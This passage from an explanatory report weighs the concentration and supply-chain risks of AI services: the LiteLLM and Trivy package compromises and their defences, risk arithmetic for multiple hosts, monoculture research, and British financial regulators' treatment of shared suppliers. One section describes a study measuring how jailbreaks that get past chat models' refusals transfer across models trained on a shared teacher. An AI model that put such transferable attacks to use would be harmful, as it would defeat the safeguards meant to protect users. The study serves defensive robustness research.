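| Separate gateways | Loss of every key after a break-in at one gateway | The same malicious release on all of them |
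| Outbound allowlist | Sending secrets to unknown domains | Sending them through an approved service |
| Authentication by default | Use of an open server by strangers | Flaws in the login, and malicious releases |

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install. A hash makes this much safer, because an attacker may be able to attach an existing version label to different code. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 version labels of the tool that runs Trivy on GitHub. Developers who had pinned one of those labels without a hash could still have received malicious code.

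The main weakness of pinning is that people leave old versions in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a later safe version. The flaw in the key check affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so anyone who pinned 1.82.6 and never updated was still running a vulnerable gateway. Pinning requires regular review of security updates, which takes staff time.

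Delaying upgrades, by three days in PyPI's example, gives other people time to find malware. TeamPCP also attacked a package called telnyx, which stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than any of the LiteLLM packages, so a one-day delay would have blocked them all. It is less certain that a delay would have worked for Trivy, because Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says LiteLLM's build ran the scanner on 24 March, five days after the malicious version appeared. If that date is right, LiteLLM would have needed a longer delay, or somebody to check Trivy's status before using it.

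A three-day delay protects users only if someone finds the malware in that time. In March, the first warning came from a user whose machine had crashed, so if everyone had waited, the discovery might only have been postponed. In October, security firms found the malicious code by examining the new package, which they can do without waiting for victims. That case makes delays look more useful, provided that such firms keep checking popular packages and can recognise the next attacker's code.

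Delays also leave known flaws open for longer. Some update tools therefore skip the wait for security fixes, but developers then have to trust whoever labels a release as a fix. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can now study a published fix and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw. In November it opened a private registry, where it plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws before making them public. This helps organisations with access to the registry, but other users stay exposed for longer without knowing it. An attacker who obtains a private fix could use it to work out how to attack users who don't have it yet.

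Trusted publishing confirms that a release came from the right build system, so an attacker who controls the build system passes the check. Mozilla.ai's article says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is close to true of the token stolen in March, because there would have been no permanent token to steal. The article also says that trusted publishing prevents anyone from using a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package, but in October attackers used three such accounts to do that at LiteLLM.

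Isolating the build steps takes little effort and would have limited the theft in March. If the scanner had run in an environment without publishing credentials, its malicious version would have found much less to steal. LiteLLM planned this change within three days of the attack. Isolation could not stop attackers who had an owner's permissions and rewrote the process. Requiring a second person's approval did not stop them either, because they also controlled that person's account. A hardware key that the approver has to touch for each release would have been a stronger barrier, though it would slow down a company that publishes fixes every day.

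Users could have discovered both attacks by comparing the published package with the source code, which was clean each time. They could have detected the October container images even more easily, because the build records listed the lookalike repository. Software can check whether that name exactly matches the expected one, while a person might overlook the hyphen. A valid signature would have falsely reassured users, since LiteLLM's own process had signed the images.

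The time between theft and use determines how much a short-lived key helps. In October the attackers waited about four and a half hours before testing the Amazon credentials, so a one-hour credential would have expired but a one-day credential would still have worked. Neither would help while the malware was still running, because it could collect each new credential as the gateway received it. Narrow permissions reduce the damage whether or not the malware is still running. In a small number of cases, the October attackers listed a company's other accounts, which they could not have done with a key that can only send requests to one model.

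An outbound allowlist limits a machine to approved network addresses. It suits gateways well because a gateway needs to contact only its model providers and a few internal services. The attackers registered the domain that received the March data only about a day before using it, so no gateway's allowlist would have included it unless somebody had approved every address containing LiteLLM's name. The October malware also checked a file on GitHub to find out where to download more code. Many build systems need GitHub, so their allowlists would have permitted the check but could still have blocked the download that followed. Programmers' laptops are harder to protect this way because their users visit new sites every day.

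## Whether to spread dependence or defend fewer components

If a company replaces one gateway with two, each holds fewer keys, but the company has two gateways to defend. Companies face the same choice with weights, inference providers and models.

The case for spreading dependence is based on the expectation that some attacks will succeed. Even a well-run supplier can hire the wrong person or install a poisoned update. If that supplier serves a tenth of the market, the rest can keep working, and the affected customers can switch to another supplier. A smaller supplier is also a less valuable target, so a thief has less reason to spend a year breaking in.

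The case for defending fewer components is that good defenders are scarce. One skilled team can protect a service that a thousand firms use, while few of those firms could afford such a team. It can also fix a flaw once for everybody. If each firm ran its own copy and 90 per cent of them updated promptly, a hundred would still be exposed. A central operator can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. It can also make safe settings the default, as Smithery's login system probably did for the tool servers it hosts. Keeping fewer copies of secret weights also gives a thief fewer places to steal them from.

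Both cases are sound, but they concern different kinds of harm.

### Copies and substitutes

Suppose a developer gives complete copies of its secret weights to five hosting companies, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious compromise in any year. A thief needs only one copy, so the yearly chance of losing the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. To get back to 2 per cent, the developer would need hosts with a chance of only 0.4 per cent each.

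A customer who can use either of two interchangeable hosts is in the opposite position. The customer loses service only if both hosts fail, which has a chance of 0.02², or 0.04 per cent. (This treats any two failures in the same year as simultaneous, so it overstates the risk.)

Real hosts may rent machines from the same cloud company or run the same inference program. Suppose 10 per cent of each host's failures come from a cause that hits all hosts together. Each host's 2 per cent chance of failure is then 0.2 points from shared causes and 1.8 from its own. The chance that both hosts fail rises to about 0.2% + (1.8%)², or 0.23 per cent, nearly six times the 0.04 per cent for independent hosts. Adding a third host would reduce it only to 0.20 per cent, while cutting shared causes from 10 per cent of failures to 1 per cent would reduce it to 0.06 per cent. A customer with two hosts therefore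 gains more from finding out what they share than from hiring a third.

| Aim | Harm occurs if | Chance with one host | Chance with several independent hosts | Chance if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights secret on five hosts | Any host fails | 2% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Keep a service running on two hosts | Both fail | 2% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Get correct answers by majority vote of three hosts | At least two fail | 2% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
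| Keep the questions sent to those three hosts private | Any host fails | 2% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Shared causes of failure greatly increase the risk to a service that relies on a backup, but they slightly reduce the risk to secrets, because something goes wrong in fewer years when failures coincide.

The bottom two rows describe the same arrangement. A bank might ask three hosts whether a payment looks fraudulent and accept the answer that at least two give. One tampered model can't decide the outcome on its own, but all three hosts see the customer's payment. Voting also works badly for longer answers, because untampered models rarely word a letter the same way.

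A developer can reverse the trade-off for a stored backup of its weights by encrypting it and splitting the key between two hosts. A thief then has to break into both, which has a 0.04 per cent chance of happening if the hosts are independent. But there is a nearly 4 per cent chance that at least one host loses its part of the key, which would leave the developer unable to open the backup. Published weights don't need to be kept secret, so extra download sites improve availability, and users can compare hashes between sites to detect tampering at one of them.

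### Ten gateways instead of one

In the earlier example, a thousand firms shared a gateway that an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of breaching, so the attack harmed 50 firms on average. If ten gateways serve 100 firms each and each gateway has the same 5 per cent chance of being breached, the average is still 50. The chance that at least one gateway is breached rises from 5 to 40 per cent, while the chance of harm to 300 firms or more drops from 5 to 1.2 per cent. Spreading the firms across gateways therefore replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses, which is better if harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it would if a thousand banks had to stop payments on the same day.

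Splitting the gateway also reduces the thief's expected gain. The single gateway gave access to $20 million and cost $150,000 to attack, for an expected gain of $850,000. Each of the ten gives access to $2 million, so attacking one yields 0.05 × $2 million − $150,000, an expected loss of $50,000. Seven equal gateways would be enough to make every attack unprofitable.

The result depends on each of the ten operators defending its gateway as well as the single operator did, which could cost ten times as much in total. If they spend less and the chance of a break-in rises to 7.5 per cent, the average number of victims rises to 75. The result also depends on the thief paying the full cost of every attack. If $100,000 of that cost is for an exploit that works on all ten gateways, attacking all of them costs $600,000 and brings an expected gain of $400,000. Ten gateways that run the same program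 therefore offer much less protection than ten that each require a separate exploit.

### When everyone should use the most accurate model

Firms that share a model also share its mistakes. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculates when this matters for farms that use models to decide how much fertiliser to apply. A farm that gets a wrong recommendation bears the loss itself. If many farms make the same mistake at once, everyone bears an additional cost, which grows with the square of the average error.

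Write r for a model's average squared error, ρ for the share of it that all users of the model have in common, and n for the number of users. The weight λ is the additional harm when everybody makes the same error, as a multiple of the private harm. If all models are equally accurate and their shared errors are independent of each other, then

loss = (r / 2) × [1 + λ × (ρ × HHI + (1 − ρ) / n)]

With many users, the last term almost vanishes because individual errors cancel out. Errors common to a model's users remain, so the loss rises linearly with the HHI. For example, with ρ = 0.25 and λ = 4, the expression in square brackets is about 2 if everyone uses one model and 1.25 if users divide equally among four, which reduces the loss by 37.5 per cent.

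In practice one model is usually better than the rest. Call the squared errors of the best and second-best models r₁ and r₂. With many users, moving some of them to the second-best model reduces the total loss only if

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

Otherwise everyone should use the best model. If the second-best model has a 20 per cent larger squared error and ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.4, so spreading dependence is worthwhile once a universal error does 40 per cent more harm than the sum of the private losses.

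The threshold rises quickly if the two models tend to make the same errors. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises it to about 0.9, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to about 28. When the correlation is above roughly 0.91, no value of λ justifies using the less accurate model, because it repeats the other's mistakes and adds more of its own.

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal crops, using published accuracy figures and allowing the average squared error to rise by at most 10 per cent. With ρ = 0.25 and λ = 20, dividing the farms among three models reduced the calculated loss by 11 to 42 per cent, although 57 to 92 per cent of farms kept the best model. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction was only 1 to 16 per cent, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared. Belgaid chose λ, ρ and the correlations for illustration, so these percentages aren't estimates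 for real farms or for AI services.

The model also assumes that errors are accidental. If an attacker targets the most widely used AI model, the largest market share matters more than the HHI. But the model explains why a market may not spread users across AI models by itself. A firm that switches to a slightly worse AI model bears the whole loss in performance but shares the benefit with everyone else.

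Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers who all adopt the same scoring rule can end up worse off together, even if the rule is the best choice for each of them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the usual worry about using one algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending, which is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. They doubt that a single algorithm increases this risk, and conclude that the remaining objections have some force but don't count decisively against monoculture in general. Their argument concerns fairness to the people an algorithm judges, so it doesn't settle whether an attacker can exploit one flaw everywhere.

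### Weaknesses that separately built models share

Researchers have known for more than a decade that an input designed to fool one image classifier can often fool others. Later studies found that attacks also transfer between chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many attacks it takes to get past every model in a group. For eight models, the number could range from one, if all of them share a weakness, to eight, if no two do.

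Researchers tried to get open models to answer harmful requests, then trained the same models on a shared teacher's outputs and tried again. The table gives the average number of attacks their search needed to get past every model in the group.

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
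| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Eight models from five developers offered fewer than eight separate obstacles even before the extra training, and fewer than four after it. A firm that buys from two developers for safety may therefore get less independence than it expects if both developers trained on outputs from the same teacher model. The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026 would make a shared teacher more likely.

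Testing models one at a time can miss most of the resistance a group loses when its members are trained on the same model's outputs. In a group of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the number of attacks needed to get past 85 per cent of the group by 15 per cent, relative to the group's size, but reduced the models' average individual resistance by only 5.3 per cent.

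These results probably overstate the danger to customers of closed models, because the attacks in the study were developed with full access to the target models. The before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effect of a shared teacher from the effect of further training, which may weaken refusals regardless of the teacher. On the other hand, the search doesn't always find the smallest set of attacks, so the true numbers may be lower than those in the table.

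Differences in design seem to help. In a simpler experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that an attacker needed more attacks against a group with several designs than against groups with only one. This suggests that a buyer who wants independent models should ask about their design and training data as well as who developed them.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, if two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent. But if half the questions are easy enough that neither model fails, and each independently fails on a fifth of the rest,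 both are wrong on 2 per cent, even though neither copied the other. The explanation matters to a researcher looking for signs of copying, but a customer who relies on one model to catch the other's errors has to plan for 2 per cent either way.

### How financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Financial regulators can ask firms directly which suppliers they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of British firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of reported relationships, and the three largest suppliers of models through an interface for 54 per cent. The 79 per cent share means that the effective number of cloud and computing suppliers is at most 4.8.

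The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave lower shares two years earlier, 73 per cent for cloud suppliers and 44 per cent for models. The increase may be partly due to who answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms. The shares also count relationships, not how much firms use each supplier.

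Firms know much less about systems they buy than about those they build. In the same survey, 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77 per cent for their own (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Outside suppliers now provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024.

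Britain's main response is to supervise the largest suppliers. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate companies whose failure would threaten the financial system. It had designated none by January 2026, when a committee of MPs called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The Treasury has since designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight was due to begin on 13 July. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for a failure.

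This approach accepts concentration and tries to make the shared supplier safer. South African regulators are considering a similar step. They published a discussion paper on 1 December that raises the idea of a category for systemically important AI suppliers, according to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the European Central Bank's warning that institutions can share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to choose shares may not think they are exposed to the same failure.

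Regulators also want firms to be able to continue when a shared supplier fails. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wants banks to consider "bare metal" recovery systems for their core services. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) describes these as entirely independent of a bank's main systems. That independence directly addresses failures with a shared cause, but a bank has to pay for equipment it hopes never to use.

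Rules based on outages can miss a model that keeps answering but gets worse. *The AI Resilience Gap* explains that British firms must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, usually thought of as a length of time. If a supplier updates its model and the new version misjudges loan applications, the service never stops, so no time counts towards that limit. To catch this, a bank would have to monitor the quality of the decisions and decide in advance how many errors count as a failure.

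### Whether customers can really switch

A second supplier helps only if the customer can move to it in time. Firms in the British survey described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, yet Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested their exit plans. The published summaries don't give the results of those tests, such as how long a switch took or how many tasks the replacement got wrong.

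An untested backup can matter more than a shared cause. Suppose the furniture shop's main host has a 2 per cent yearly chance of failing, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the backup won't work when needed, perhaps because the prompts work only with the original model. The chance of losing the assistant is 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 0.63 per cent. This is less than a third of the risk with no backup, but nearly 16 times the 0.04 per cent given by the simple calculation.

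According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, a Bank of England article on using AI for cyber defence suggests modular systems, in which an orchestration layer can coordinate several tools and reduce early dependence on one supplier. This makes switching suppliers easier, but every tool then depends on the same orchestration layer.

Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI* reports that the rating agency Moody's suggests using several suppliers or open models. The shop could use an open model on its own server during an outage at its usual host, if it could reach that model without the usual gateway. The model might share weaknesses with the one it replaces, but that matters little if the shop only needs to tell customers where their tables are.

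The shop could test the backup by sending it one request in a hundred every day, which would soon reveal a broken prompt or an expired key. If the backup belonged to another company, that company would see 1 per cent of the customers' messages, so the shop might prefer to use invented orders for most tests.
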